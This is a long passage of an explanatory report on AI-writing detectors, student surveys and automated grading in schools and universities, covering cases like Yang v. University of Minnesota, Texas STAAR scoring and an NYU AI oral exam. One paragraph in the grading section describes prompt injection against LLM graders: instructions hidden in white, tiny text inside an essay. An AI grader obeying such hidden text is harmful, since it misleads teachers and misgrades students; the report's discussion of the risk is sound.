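
In another case, an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic to be useful, and cited a detection tool's result indicating that AI had written part of the feedback. The university said that its markers had used a set template and no AI. The OIA rejected this complaint too.

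### Yang v. University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang was expelled, the most severe penalty in any case described here. Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, sat an exam in August 2024 that allowed course materials but forbade AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reported in Minnesota Lawyer that four faculty graders became suspicious and one of them ran the questions through an AI program and found its answers comparable to Yang's. Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response and chose a formal hearing over an informal resolution that would also have meant expulsion.

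Yang had an advocate at the hearing, and both sides presented exhibits and cross-examined witnesses. The panel concluded unanimously that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. It relied on irrelevant sources, missing citations, Yang's excuses and inconsistent testimony, and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. It did not rely on detector evidence, although Yang complained that the university had shown it an AI-probability score.

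Yang challenged the decision in several courts. A federal judge dismissed one suit in October 2025 because, according to Steptoe's summary, Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and a route of appeal. On February 2, 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed the university's decision. It held that substantial evidence in the record supported the finding and that Yang had months to prepare for the AI evidence, even though he received a link to some of it only at the end of the hearing.

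Part of the evidence that the panel accepted was weak by the standards of the experiments. Admissions officers were much worse than commercial software at recognising AI writing, and Yang's graders may or may not have been better. Comparing an exam answer with an AI's answer is also risky, because many competent students will make the same points. The other evidence does not depend on anyone's judgement of style, and the panel weighed all of the evidence together after hearing from Yang.

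### What the reviewers looked at

Newby successfully challenged a workshop requirement, while Yang lost a challenge to expulsion, and the difference was the process each university followed. Minnesota gave Yang a hearing and a chance to challenge each piece of evidence. Adelphi gave Newby a notice and an appeal to the person who had sent it. The OIA similarly examined whether a university had shared its evidence, considered the student's reply and explained its decision. None of these bodies tested a detector or set out to establish independently who wrote the text.

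The outcome of a case therefore may not show whether the university was right about the student. Steptoe advises universities to treat a detector as a screening tool and let students challenge its reliability. That would help an innocent student only if they had grounds for a challenge, and a percentage alone provides few. The autistic student in the OIA's case had planning notes and drafts to offer as evidence, although the first panel did not consider them properly.

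Cases like these are good evidence of harm, because an annulled finding means that a student spent months fighting a decision the university had no sound basis for, whether or not the student used AI. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Newby's parents ran other detectors and his lawyers took the case to court, while many students in his position would have attended the workshop and said nothing. The OIA publishes summaries that are instructive to universities, so the outcomes in them may not be typical of its caseload. The assignments in Yang's and Newby's cases also date from 2024, before the tests that found the best detectors so accurate.

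Court records are even less useful for counting AI-written essays that passed as human work, because the students who submitted them have no reason to complain.

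## Surveys of students and teachers

Court and university records leave out students who quietly accepted a penalty and those who were never caught. Surveys can reach both groups, but the results depend on what people will admit and how the questions are worded.

### How many teachers use detectors

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on technology policy and consumer rights, runs the surveys that most news reports quote. Education Week (2024) described the one from December 2023, which covered a nationally representative sample of 460 public school teachers of grades 6 to 12, whose pupils are about 11 to 18 years old. A second article, also from Education Week (2024), reported that 68% of them had used an AI detector, far more than the year before. For the school year 2024–25 the figure was 43%, according to The Independent's *Who loses when AI detection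 tools fail?*

The sampling error for a survey of 460 teachers is only about four points, so either detector use fell sharply or the two surveys used different questions. An email from the Center for Democracy & Technology, *New Survey Research from CDT Reveals Educators’ Struggle with Generative AI Detection* (2024), described the 68% as teachers who used a detector regularly. If that wording is accurate, the fall would be larger than it looks, because the 43% includes teachers who used one only occasionally. It is safer to treat the two figures as separate results than as a trend.

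Neither percentage measures how much teachers rely on the results. A teacher who once pasted an essay into a free website counts the same as one who checks every paper, and the figures don't separate free tools from products such as Pangram, though their error rates are very different. In December 2023, 78% of the teachers said their school approved of using detectors, but approval isn't universal. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes a teacher in Prince George's County, Maryland, who suspected a student named Ostovitz after using a detector. The school district doesn't pay for that detector, and its staff training advises against relying on such tools. Someone who met the teacher told NPR that the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. Resolving a detector's suspicion through conversation is roughly what DePaul and Chicago ask of their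 instructors.

### Why teachers want them

CDT asked teachers whether they used detectors, so its figures are only indirect evidence that teachers want them. A teacher who finds a detector without the district's help presumably wants one, as did the instructors at Washington State who protested when the university cancelled theirs.

Teachers have lost a source of information about their students. A paragraph on the theme of a short story used to show whether a student had read the story, thought about it and could explain it. Now a polished paragraph may show only that the student typed a prompt (Fortune, 2026). *Hand in Hand*, by Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, is based on CDT's 2024–25 survey, in which many teachers said that AI made it harder to verify that work was original. Nearly three quarters worried that it creates distractions or complicates grading, GovTech reported.

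In the December 2023 survey, only about a quarter of teachers felt very effective at recognising AI work unaided. Teachers' doubts seem justified, given how badly the admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study did at the same task.

### Accusations, and the fear of them

In 2023–24, 63% of the teachers CDT surveyed said that students had got into trouble over an accusation of AI use, up from 48% the year before. The share of students accused may be much smaller. If 100 teachers have 100 students each, and 63 of the teachers each know of one accused student, then 63 of the 10,000 students have been accused (0.6%), or fewer if some teachers have the same student in mind. The 63% also includes accusations against students who had used AI, not only false ones.

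No national survey seems to have established how many students have been falsely accused. The number would be hard to measure because guilty students have a reason to say they are innocent, which would inflate it, and innocent students who accepted the accusation may not want to report it, which would lower it.

Colleges4us' *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?* lists false accusations among the worries that students reported in national surveys by RAND, a US research organisation, but gives no percentage. Better figures come from a British survey, *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026). The polling company Savanta questioned 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the student population. The margin of error is about three percentage points. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) publishes the survey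 each year, and Kortext, a company that sells AI study tools, sponsors it.

The students chose from a list the reasons that made them less likely to use AI tools in their studies. The most common, at 42%, was "Being accused of cheating by my institution". That option wasn't limited to false accusations, so students who never use AI but fear being wrongly flagged could have chosen it, as could students who break the rules and fear getting caught.

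The fear also doesn't keep most students away from AI. In the same survey, 94% said they had used it to prepare assessed work, so at least 36% of all respondents must have used it despite naming the fear of an accusation as a deterrent. Much of that use was harmless or permitted, such as having a chatbot explain a concept.

Some of the questions appear in several years of the survey, which makes it possible to see what has changed.

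| Students who said they… | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| used AI for assessed work | 53% | 89% | 94% |
| put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| generated text with AI and edited it with a digital tool | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| were less likely to use AI for fear of an accusation | – | 53% | 42% |
| were less likely to use AI because their institution discourages or bans it | – | 31% | 21% |
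| found that assessment had changed a lot because of AI | – | 56% | 65% |

Between the last two surveys, students became less likely to fear an accusation and more likely to paste in AI text, which suggests that detectors are a weak deterrent. Looser rules may explain part of the change, since the share of students who felt that their institution encouraged them to use AI rose from 28% to 36%. Stephenson and Armstrong also warn against precise comparisons of the questions on assessed work, because they add new options each year.

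### Rewriting to avoid a flag

HEPI invited students to explain their views in their own words. About 16% of the sample, or roughly 170 people, said AI had made their student experience worse, and several mentioned false accusations. One described "the anxiety of avoiding certain words in essays" that a detector might flag. Another worried constantly about detection despite never having used AI to write an assignment, and a third said that people with good literacy skills often face accusations. Stephenson and Armstrong don't say how many students made such comments.

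Dantonio's *Students Are Using AI to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, an article for the website Hackr.io, describes a fuller routine in which students paste their own essays into one or more detectors before handing them in, rewrite whatever the software flags, and swap good sentences for clumsier ones. Some also use humanizers. These habits certainly exist, but the article gives no figures and no national survey seems to have asked how common any of them is, so they could be rare or widespread.

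This is the ripple effect that Selbst and colleagues described. It's an odd sort of escalation, because honest students respond to the detector in ways that take up their time and make their essays worse, without helping the students who cheat.

Critics who predict an arms race mainly expect cheating students to adapt. HEPI's lists of AI uses don't include humanizers, and the closest item is generating text and then editing it with a digital tool. Its share more than tripled between the 2024 and 2025 surveys and then stopped growing. If humanizers had spread quickly among British undergraduates during 2025, it should have risen again. This is weak evidence, because the item also covers ordinary editing programs such as Grammarly, and students who have paid for software to deceive a university have the strongest reason not to report it. Undetectable AI claims 22 million users, which would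 suggest wider use, but the company sells the software, and nobody knows how many of those users are students.

### What students admit and what software finds

In the HEPI survey, 12% said they had put AI text directly into assessed work. In Isley and colleagues' study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of the 2025 applicants, although the programme banned AI-written essays.

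British undergraduates and American applicants are in different situations, and the applicants had several essays each in which to use AI, so the gap doesn't measure lying. Shame probably explains some of the gap, and the survey's wording may explain more. Besides the 12%, 25% of the students in the HEPI survey said they had generated text and edited it before including it in their work, and 17% said they had edited it with a digital tool. The three answers add up to 54% if nobody chose more than one. A student who changes a few phrases in a generated paragraph can truthfully choose "edited", and a detector will probably still flag the paragraph.

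Shame also has less effect on people who see nothing wrong with what they did. In the HEPI survey, 15% considered it acceptable to include AI text directly in their work, slightly more than had done so. Asking other people about students' AI use gives less accurate answers. *Schools Are Banning AI. Students Are Using It Anyway*, in the newsletter psychoftech, reports a national survey by the University of Southern California in November 2025, which found that teenagers used AI for schoolwork whatever their school's policy and that their parents underestimated how much.

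### How many assessments can AI complete?

Surveys of students can't show whether AI would earn them a good mark. In the HEPI survey, 42% of students thought AI content would get a good grade in their subject, but only 25% of arts and humanities students did. The Office for Students (England's regulator) and Advance HE consulted the 244 staff and 91 students mentioned earlier on this question between June and September 2026.

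The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can "frequently" use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge and skills the assessments are meant to test. Its executive summary gives no figure for "frequently". The research also found, as Goldbach noted, that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised, but that is the share exposed to AI use, not the share AI can pass.

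The regulator's page *Artificial intelligence in higher education* (2026) lists round tables, interviews and an online survey, a method not designed to produce such a number. The finding is therefore a judgement by people who work and study in universities, supported by published research. People who come to a round table about AI probably have stronger views on it than their colleagues do, and staff outnumbered students by nearly three to one.

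Researchers at the University of Reading tested detection directly by submitting AI-generated work to their own university's assessments, and 94% of it went undetected, according to *Revealed*, a 2025 news article on cheating in UK universities. The test covered only one university and took place in 2024 or earlier. A report by the think tank Policy Exchange covers more institutions. It found that four fifths of them rely on assessments that "could be" highly vulnerable to cheating, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). This is weaker evidence because it is a count of institutions that set such assessments, not a measure of how much AI work goes undetected.

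The Office for Students also concludes that detectors don't consistently and reliably identify AI use. That is true of many products and of humanized text, but it is too sweeping for Pangram and GPTZero on text straight from a model. The Office for Students finds, too, that students are often unclear about whether and how they may use AI in assessed work, and that universities usually can't establish conclusively whether a student has followed the policy. These problems would remain even if detectors were perfect, because detecting AI use doesn't show that a student broke a rule if nobody explained the rule.

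In *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, McVitty (2026), editor of the higher education website Wonkhe, sums up the message as being that AI detection is "a dead-end strategy", and finds the conclusions fairly obvious. The OfS, the regulator, now urges universities to consider in-person and closed-book exams (*OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’*, Times Higher Education, 2026).

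The share of students who say assessment has changed a lot rose from 56% to 65%. This is some evidence against Morozov's expectation that a quick remedy draws support away from reform, because British universities changed their assessments while many of them still had detectors. The evidence would be stronger if the survey compared universities that kept detectors with universities that dropped them.

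### Trust

About half of the teachers in CDT's December 2023 survey said AI had made them more distrustful of their students' work, but nobody has separated this effect from the effect of AI detectors. More recently, K-12 Dive reported that about half of students feel less connected to their teacher when they use AI in class, and GovTech put the figure at 56%, but this result is not about detection.

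Students also distrust one another. McVitty reports that they are anxious about declaring their own AI use while suspecting their peers of getting away with more. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), in *Making AI work for students*, a blog post by officials of the two bodies behind the research, add that some students felt pressure to use AI because it looked like the most reliable route to a good grade, and that many were frustrated that their institutions seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. One student in the HEPI survey complained that classmates who used AI in their essays were scoring higher. In the student newspaper The Boar, Goodman's *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* (2026) quotes Aina Saputro, a first-year student of English and creative writing, who fears that AI's output will undermine the effort that goes into coursework.

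So some honest students lose confidence because universities check for AI, and others because the checks don't work. A detector with very few errors could reassure both groups, but only if students knew which product their university used and believed the published error rates. Students at Washington State and Melbourne couldn't see their own detection scores.

Accuracy may matter less than what students think a course is for. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) argues that the gap between submitting work and understanding it predates AI, and that the design of assessments is widening it. Advance HE's *What incoming students actually know about AI* reports that, in Wonkhe's research, students who felt that their course mainly rewards outputs used AI at nearly twice the rate of those who felt that it values thinking. The cause could run either way, since students who already rely on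 AI may find it convenient to believe that their course rewards only the finished product.

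## Automated grading of student work

Students who think a course rewards only the finished product have even less reason to write it themselves if a program will grade it. Automated grading software, which scores or comments on student work, predates ChatGPT, and school systems adopted much of it to save money. It becomes robot solutionism when teachers use it to get through work that AI may have written, or when they replace essays they no longer trust with an exam that an AI conducts. Both uses depend on how well the software's grades match a careful reader's.

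### How a machine gives a mark

The older systems imitate human scorers. Texas uses one for the written answers in STAAR, its state school tests. To build it, the state collected 3,000 answers that people had scored twice (The Texas Tribune, 2024). The program measures features of each answer and learns which combinations went with which human scores. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing tests, lists features including grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, and others related to meaning. For essays, the agency fits two such models, each to the scores of a different human reader, and combines their results.

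An LLM can grade essays without a large set of scored answers, which makes it practical for a class of 30. The teacher gives it the assignment, a rubric (a list of criteria with the points each can earn), the essay to be graded, and perhaps a few sample essays with their marks, then asks for a score and comments explaining it. Some products let the teacher choose strict or generous grading, so two teachers can submit the same essay and get different marks.

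A feature-based engine gives the same essay the same score every time until someone retrains it. An LLM normally chooses at random among likely words, so a second run may produce a different mark.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of a grading program is exact agreement, the share of essays to which it gives the same score as a human reader. This treats a near miss and a wild error alike, and it is high by luck when most essays earn the same score. Test companies therefore also use quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the gap between the two scores on each essay and compares the total with what chance would produce:

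κ = 1 − (total squared gap) / (total squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose a teacher marks ten essays from 0 to 2, giving three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. A program agrees with the teacher on eight essays but swaps a 0 and a 1 on the other two. Those two marks are each off by one point, so the squared differences add up to 2. Shuffling the program's marks at random among the ten essays would give an average total of 12. Kappa is therefore 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. The table compares this program with two others that mark the same essays.

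| Program | Exact agreement | Total squared gap | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps a 0 and a 1 | 80% | 2 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Swaps a 0 and a 2 | 80% | 8 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Gives every essay a 1 | 40% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The program that gives every essay a 1 is never off by more than a point, but its marks don't show which essays are better, and its kappa is zero.

Texas requires the kappa, a measure of agreement, between its engine and the human score to be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human readers. To check this in spring 2024, the state sent about a tenth of the answers to people who could not see the engine's score. Readers gave each essay 0 to 3 points for ideas and 0 to 2 for conventions such as grammar. Two readers gave the same score to 60% to 74% of essays, depending on the essay question and the criterion, with a kappa of 0.67 to 0.84. The kappa between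 a reader and one of the engine's models was 0.67 to 0.87. On short answers, the engine matched the final human score 87% of the time on average, and two readers matched each other 85% of the time.

These figures are good evidence that human graders are inconsistent, since trained readers using the same rubric disagreed on at least a quarter of the essays. They don't show that the engine grades better than people do. Each reader's scores reflect personal quirks, while a model fitted to thousands of scores comes close to the score a typical reader would give. The model can therefore agree with each reader slightly more often than two readers agree with each other. If typical readers undervalue an unusual essay, the engine will too.

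An individual student's mark is less certain than the kappas suggest. Texas adds the two readers' scores, so it reports ideas out of 6 and conventions out of 4. On those scales, the engine matched the human score on only 49% to 61% of essays and was off by two or more points on 7% to 13%. The errors mostly cancelled out, so the average scores were close. The largest gap was in third-grade conventions, where the engine's average was 1.39 and the human average 1.54.

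The engine did best on the narrowest task. When pupils had to rewrite a sentence correctly for one point, its grades matched human grades 93% to 98% of the time. A program can grade that kind of exercise very well, but essays leave more room for judgement, and their grades vary more among both machines and people.

### Who checks the machine

People scored 28% of the 9.69 million answers that Texas pupils wrote for those tests. Among essays, 9.0% went to a human reader at random, 16.5% because the engine's score was doubtful, and 3.7% because the answer looked unusual. In all these cases, the human score replaced the engine's. Nobody read the other 71% of essays, and only the random group shows how the engine performs on ordinary ones. The agency found that the engine did poorly on the doubtful answers, which suggests it was sending people the right ones. According to the Texas Education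 Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people score all of the Spanish-language tests.

Parents and school districts can pay to have a person rescore an answer, and the state waives the fee if the score changes. The Austin Chronicle reported that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores in December 2025 after their district sent tests back, and that a few schools rose a letter grade in the state's ratings. Dallas submitted more than 5,000 tests, and readers raised the scores on about a third of them. The state's ratings matter because it had taken over four low-scoring districts since October.

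The rescoring results could come from errors in both directions, so they don't prove that the engine marks too harshly. On the 2024 figures, a reader would change the engine's score for ideas on roughly 40% to 50% of essays. If half of those changes were upward, 20% to 25% of essays picked at random would gain. A district presumably sends in the tests it thinks were scored too low, and each test has several written answers that could change, so a third gaining is not surprising. David DeMatthews, who studies education policy at the University of Texas, was concerned by the results but did not consider them decisive, and he worried more that people would stop checking the engines over time. A fair test would also have a second reader rescore answers that people had marked, to see how many of those scores would rise.

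According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, a technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests. A teacher in Lowell noticed in July that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of them. Two scores were off by a point or two, and she gave a 6 to the third essay, which had received 0 out of 7. The state's contractor, Cognia, then had the affected essays rescored.

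*Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the official account from Massachusetts's education department (DESE), says that people check 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8. If the fault struck at random, that check should have included about 140 of the bad scores. But people would have read some 75,000 essays, and if their scores differed from the machine's as often as readers' scores did in Texas, thousands of those essays would have shown a gap of two points or more. A spot check can reveal that an engine's scores have drifted on average, but it can easily miss a small group of absurd scores. The teacher caught the fault because of familiarity with the pupils' writing. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking one essay in ten may not be enough when the stakes are high.

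The department also said the fault affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but its own total comes to nearly ten essays per district.

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, does not allow a machine to be the only marker. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the exam provider Gateway Qualifications, explains that the rules define an assessor as a person. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) repeated the position in January and called AI "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking, but promising for training markers and checking their work. The accompanying working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), discusses ways to combine human and machine marking.

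| Test | Essays a person reads | How the essays are chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, spring 2024 | 29% | 9% at random, the rest because the score was doubtful or the essay unusual |
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | 10% | To check the machine's scores |
| Massachusetts, grade 10 | 100% | Every essay gets one human and one machine score |
| England, regulated qualifications | 100% | Marks must rest on a person's judgement |

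Ofqual argued that LLMs lack true understanding, but this is hard to test and may not matter if their marks are accurate. It based its verdict on accuracy on discussions with technology experts, academics and exam boards, and did not report a new experiment. Its point about appeals is more persuasive. Students in England can challenge a mark and have it reviewed, and the reviewer needs to know why the marker gave it. An LLM will write a justification on request, but nobody can be sure that the justification describes how it arrived at the mark. Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, also wrote that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their work, and that the system works because people trust it.

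### Writing for the machine

Les Perelman of MIT showed that a grading engine can reward nonsense. His Babel Generator, a program that turns three keywords into an essay, produced the claim that history "never will be precipitously but blithely ensconced". In an NPR report that Ravitch, an education historian, quoted in 2018, Perelman submitted such an essay to the automated scorer for practice questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and received 6 out of 6. He also pointed out that a student could date the War of 1812 to 1945 without losing marks, because the engine could not check facts.

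Pupils could not use the Babel Generator in an exam, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often they get undeserved marks. The same NPR report had better evidence from Utah, where machines alone scored the state tests. One pupil did well with a page of the letter "b". Others wrote one good paragraph and pasted it four times, or padded their essays with long quotations from the passage they were supposed to analyse. An official said the state changed its code each time to catch the new trick.

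Texas's engine now has rules against most of these tricks. It gives zero to an essay that mainly repeats itself, or in which 80% of the text comes from the passage or the question. It sends any answer full of words that weren't in its training sample to a human reader, so a Babel essay might well go to one. This is the kind of arms race that critics predict for detectors, but the testing companies seem to have kept up, perhaps because pupils get one supervised attempt and can't test their tricks against the engine beforehand.

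LLM graders are vulnerable to prompt injection, which would not work on the older engines. The model receives the student's essay as text, like the teacher's instructions, so a student can hide an instruction in it. In the newsletter essay *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, Watkins, a writing teacher, describes the usual method, typing the instruction in white at the smallest font size. Job applicants already do this to get past AI screening, and Watkins expects students to follow, but gives no figures for how often it works. Teachers can defeat this version by stripping out the formatting and reading the text, much as Shill and Nandi got detectors working again by removing invisible characters. Teachers who only upload the files and copy down the marks will not see the hidden instruction.

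LLM graders might also prefer prose that resembles their own. In Isley and colleagues' admissions study, an LLM's scores for the essays rose after ChatGPT's release, while human officers marked down essays they suspected were written with AI. The higher scores may have been deserved, because AI plausibly improved the writing. To tell improvement from bias, a study would need teachers to grade the same essays as the LLM without knowing which ones AI had polished.

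AI graders can push students towards a duller style even if they don't favour AI text. In a 2024 essay for Inside Higher Ed, a writing instructor at the University of Southern California described commenting on students' papers unaided and then running them through several chatbots. The chatbots gave much the same feedback whatever the paper's quality. They recommended the five-paragraph structure that the instructor wanted students to outgrow, and they could not distinguish a student who had ignored structure from one who was attempting something ambitious. In one paper the argument did not support the thesis, but the chatbots missed this until the instructor told them there was a problem. This was an informal trial of older models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

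### A detection company sells a grader

GPTZero, which became known for detecting AI writing, began selling software in 2025 that uses AI to grade student work. Watkins found this outrageous for a detection company. The company seems aware of how it looks. In *AI Reviewer*, a company post about relaunching the product, Esau and Barlow describe the worst case as one in which students and teachers use AI "to write and then grade papers that no human ever actually reads".

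Esau and Barlow recommend several ways to avoid it. Teachers can use the software on early drafts and save their attention for the final version, or use it to check spelling and citations while they judge the reasoning. They should tell students about the software, and should return AI marks that nobody has looked at only if they label them and the marks barely count. GPTZero's guide to grading tools instead promotes software that marks a whole class in a few clicks and delivers the results to students instantly, which leaves teachers no time to look at them.

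To avoid grading AI-written essays as student work, GPTZero sells its detector and grader together, and its product page offers AI and plagiarism reports as part of the final review. Checking who wrote an essay before grading it makes sense, but the check depends on the detector's accuracy. In Karr and colleagues' tests, GPTZero caught about 4% of abstracts that had been through a humanizer. An AI essay disguised this way would usually get past the detector and receive comments addressed to a student who didn't write it.

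GPTZero also sells to students, and its *Meet Your New Study Sidekick* advertises a program that scores practice essays for tests such as the TOEFL. For someone preparing alone, that is probably better than no feedback. But a student can also submit an essay repeatedly and keep whatever raises the score, which is practice at scoring well with the program and may or may not improve their writing.

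### An AI examiner at New York University

Panos Ipeirotis, who teaches at New York University's business school, stopped relying on essays as evidence of what students understood and had an AI question them aloud, which he called "fighting fire with fire", according to Fortune. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the final exam of their undergraduate course on managing AI products, which 36 students took in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Students had been submitting polished analyses of their projects, but many could not explain a single decision in them when the teachers asked in class.

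They did not consider detectors a solution, partly because of sources from 2023. But their main reason applies to any detector. Even if software could prove that a student typed every word, that would not show that the student understood the project.

Students took the exam at home, at any time within a nine-day window, and recorded themselves on a webcam. The voice agent asked about the student's own project and then discussed a business case from the course, following up on each answer. Three LLMs from the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 families then each scored the transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria, quoting the student to support every score. Each model read the other two's assessments and could revise its scores. A Claude model combined everything into a mark out of 20 and a feedback report.

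*NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams*, in The Decoder, gave the cost as 42 cents per student, and Washington Square News (2026) gave it as about 45 cents. Ipeirotis and Rizakos's paper reports grading costs of 29 cents per exam in the autumn and 96 cents in the spring, when the final step used a more expensive model. These figures leave out the voice service, which cost $99 a month. Including one month of it would bring the autumn total to about $3 per student. For large classes that exceed the subscription's limits, Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute exam would cost $3.40, about a seventh of the cost of two human graders at $25 an hour. Writing the questions and the rubric took another four to eight hours.

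#### Do the marks mean anything?

The three models disagreed a good deal at first. In the autumn, Gemini's average mark was 16.3 out of 20, GPT-5's 13.7 and Claude's 13.0, and all three gave the same score on a criterion only 29% of the time. After each model was shown the others' reasons, that rose to 74%. In the spring, it rose from 49% to 86%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos also report Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa, with 0.80 the usual threshold for good agreement. Alpha rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the autumn and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the spring.

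The graders had seen one another's marks by the later rounds, so the later figures, though impressive, don't measure independent agreement. Texas kept the engine's scores from its human readers for this reason. The first-round figures are the better guide to how reliable a single LLM is, and they fall short of the threshold. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that the models may simply have drifted towards each other, though they think the models based their arguments on the transcripts.

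Ipeirotis and Rizakos also compared the models' marks with those of the instructor and a teaching assistant, who graded all 36 autumn exams themselves. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's. Gemini was the most lenient of the three models, and the other two had pulled its marks down. After reading the quotations that the stricter models cited for each deduction, the instructor conceded most of their points. He may have been too kind at first, as Ipeirotis and Rizakos think, perhaps because he knew that the course had covered some topics badly. But reading a list of well-documented faults may also make a grader harsher than the work deserves. The comparison was not blinded, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos say that high agreement among the models doesn't establish that the marks are correct.

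A person now reviews any exam on which the models still differ by more than a set margin, which in the spring meant one student out of 37. This check is much less thorough than either state's, and it can't catch a mistake that all three models make.

The marks from the AI exam were useful to the teachers. In the autumn, students averaged only 1.94 out of 4 on designing experiments, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos realised that they had given the subject too little class time. After they changed the syllabus, the next group averaged 2.70. They accept, though, that a human examiner might have noticed the gap by the third or fourth student.

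#### What the students thought

In the autumn, the voice agent often asked several questions at once and interrupted students with "Are you there?" while they were thinking. Students found its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, condescending. It was instructed to choose one of eight business cases at random, but it chose the same case in six of the first seven exams, so later students could have guessed which case they would get. For the spring, Ipeirotis and Rizakos moved the random choice into ordinary code, used a calmer voice and added a check that cut the share of turns with multiple questions from 31% to 11%, but the agent still interrupted students.

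| Students who answered the survey | Autumn 2025 (30) | Spring 2026 (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Said it tested their actual understanding | 70% | 66% |
| Found the questions clear | 33% | 78% |
| Felt the AI was a fair evaluator | 33% | 56% |
| Found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Preferred a written exam | 57% | 53% |
| Preferred an oral exam with a person | 27% | 19% |
| Preferred an oral exam with an AI | 13% | 25% |

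The student newspaper, Washington Square News, reported that 70% of respondents thought the exam "better assessed" their comprehension, but the survey asked only whether it tested their understanding, not how it compared with other exams. The spring improvements coincided with the repairs, but the two groups were different people and may also have differed in their trust in AI. Only two students asked for a new mark, and neither got one.

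An exam like this can disadvantage students who think slowly or in a second language. One wrote that the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". But some students with anxiety said they found the AI less stressful than typical exams.

The exam can't stop a student who listens to another AI through an earpiece and repeats its answers fluently, in which case one AI would be examining another. Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit that neither the transcript nor the video would reveal this. They claim only that cheating on the exam takes more effort than pasting in an essay, which seems right, because a student has to keep up with the follow-up questions in real time.

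The AI oral exam is still a better answer to AI than a detector in one respect. Morozov complains that quick remedies leave the assignment unchanged, but this one replaced it with a conversation that most of the students thought tested what they knew. The case for using an AI instead of a teacher is mainly economic, since a teacher would need about 13 hours to question the autumn class alone. Ipeirotis and Rizakos don't claim that their exam is better than one given by a person, only that it is better than no oral exam, which they think is the real alternative for most courses.

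### When AI grades AI

In spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Mike Sharples described students using AI to write assignments and teachers using AI to assess them. "Nobody learns, nobody gains," he wrote in a passage that Watkins quotes. The philosopher Barry Lam joked that if students hand in ChatGPT's work, he will have ChatGPT grade it, and "we can all go to the beach", a remark that Esau and Barlow repeat.

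That argument contains a claim about measurement and a claim about learning, and they need different answers. A mark on an AI-written essay does not measure the student, even if a professor grades it with great care. When pupils write the essays themselves, as they did in the Texas state test, a program's mark gives the school about as much information as one reader's would. The validity of the mark therefore depends mainly on whether the student did the work. Automated grading makes it worse mostly by removing the person most likely to notice an invented reference or a sudden change of style.

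The claim about learning is stronger. Watkins thinks responding to students' writing is much of what a writing teacher does, so a teacher who checks a machine's comments has handed over the job itself. The comments help nobody if the student didn't write the essay either. But fast comments may help a good deal on essays that students wrote themselves, particularly on drafts they will revise, since many teachers have no time to mark every draft. Watkins accepts a version of this in a programme called PAIRR, where students review each other's drafts, ask an AI to review the same drafts, compare the two sets of comments critically and then revise. The AI gives no mark, and the student has to decide whether it is right.

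The time saved depends on the kind of work. *This AI Tool Cut One Teacher's Grading Time in Half* (Klein, 2024) describes Aimee Knaus, a middle-school teacher in Wisconsin who used to spend more than two hours grading a class's programming projects. A tool from the nonprofit Code.org and a Stanford laboratory roughly halved that time. The writing instructor in Inside Higher Ed, by contrast, took longer to get useful comments out of chatbots than to write them alone. Each report covers one teacher and early tools, but both fit the pattern in Texas, where the engine was far more dependable on a corrected sentence than on an essay. A teacher can quickly check whether a program marked a piece of code correctly, but checking its assessment of an argument requires reading the essay, which is most of the work of grading it.

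Human inconsistency is a good argument for using a machine as a second reader. Esau and Barlow observe that a teacher doesn't grade the thirtieth essay the same way as the first, and trained readers in Texas disagree with each other, which shows that graders can be inconsistent even when they are fresh. In grade 10, Massachusetts gives every essay both a human and a machine score, so an absurd zero from the machine would stand out against the human score. But the state still has to pay a person to read every essay, which removes most of the saving.

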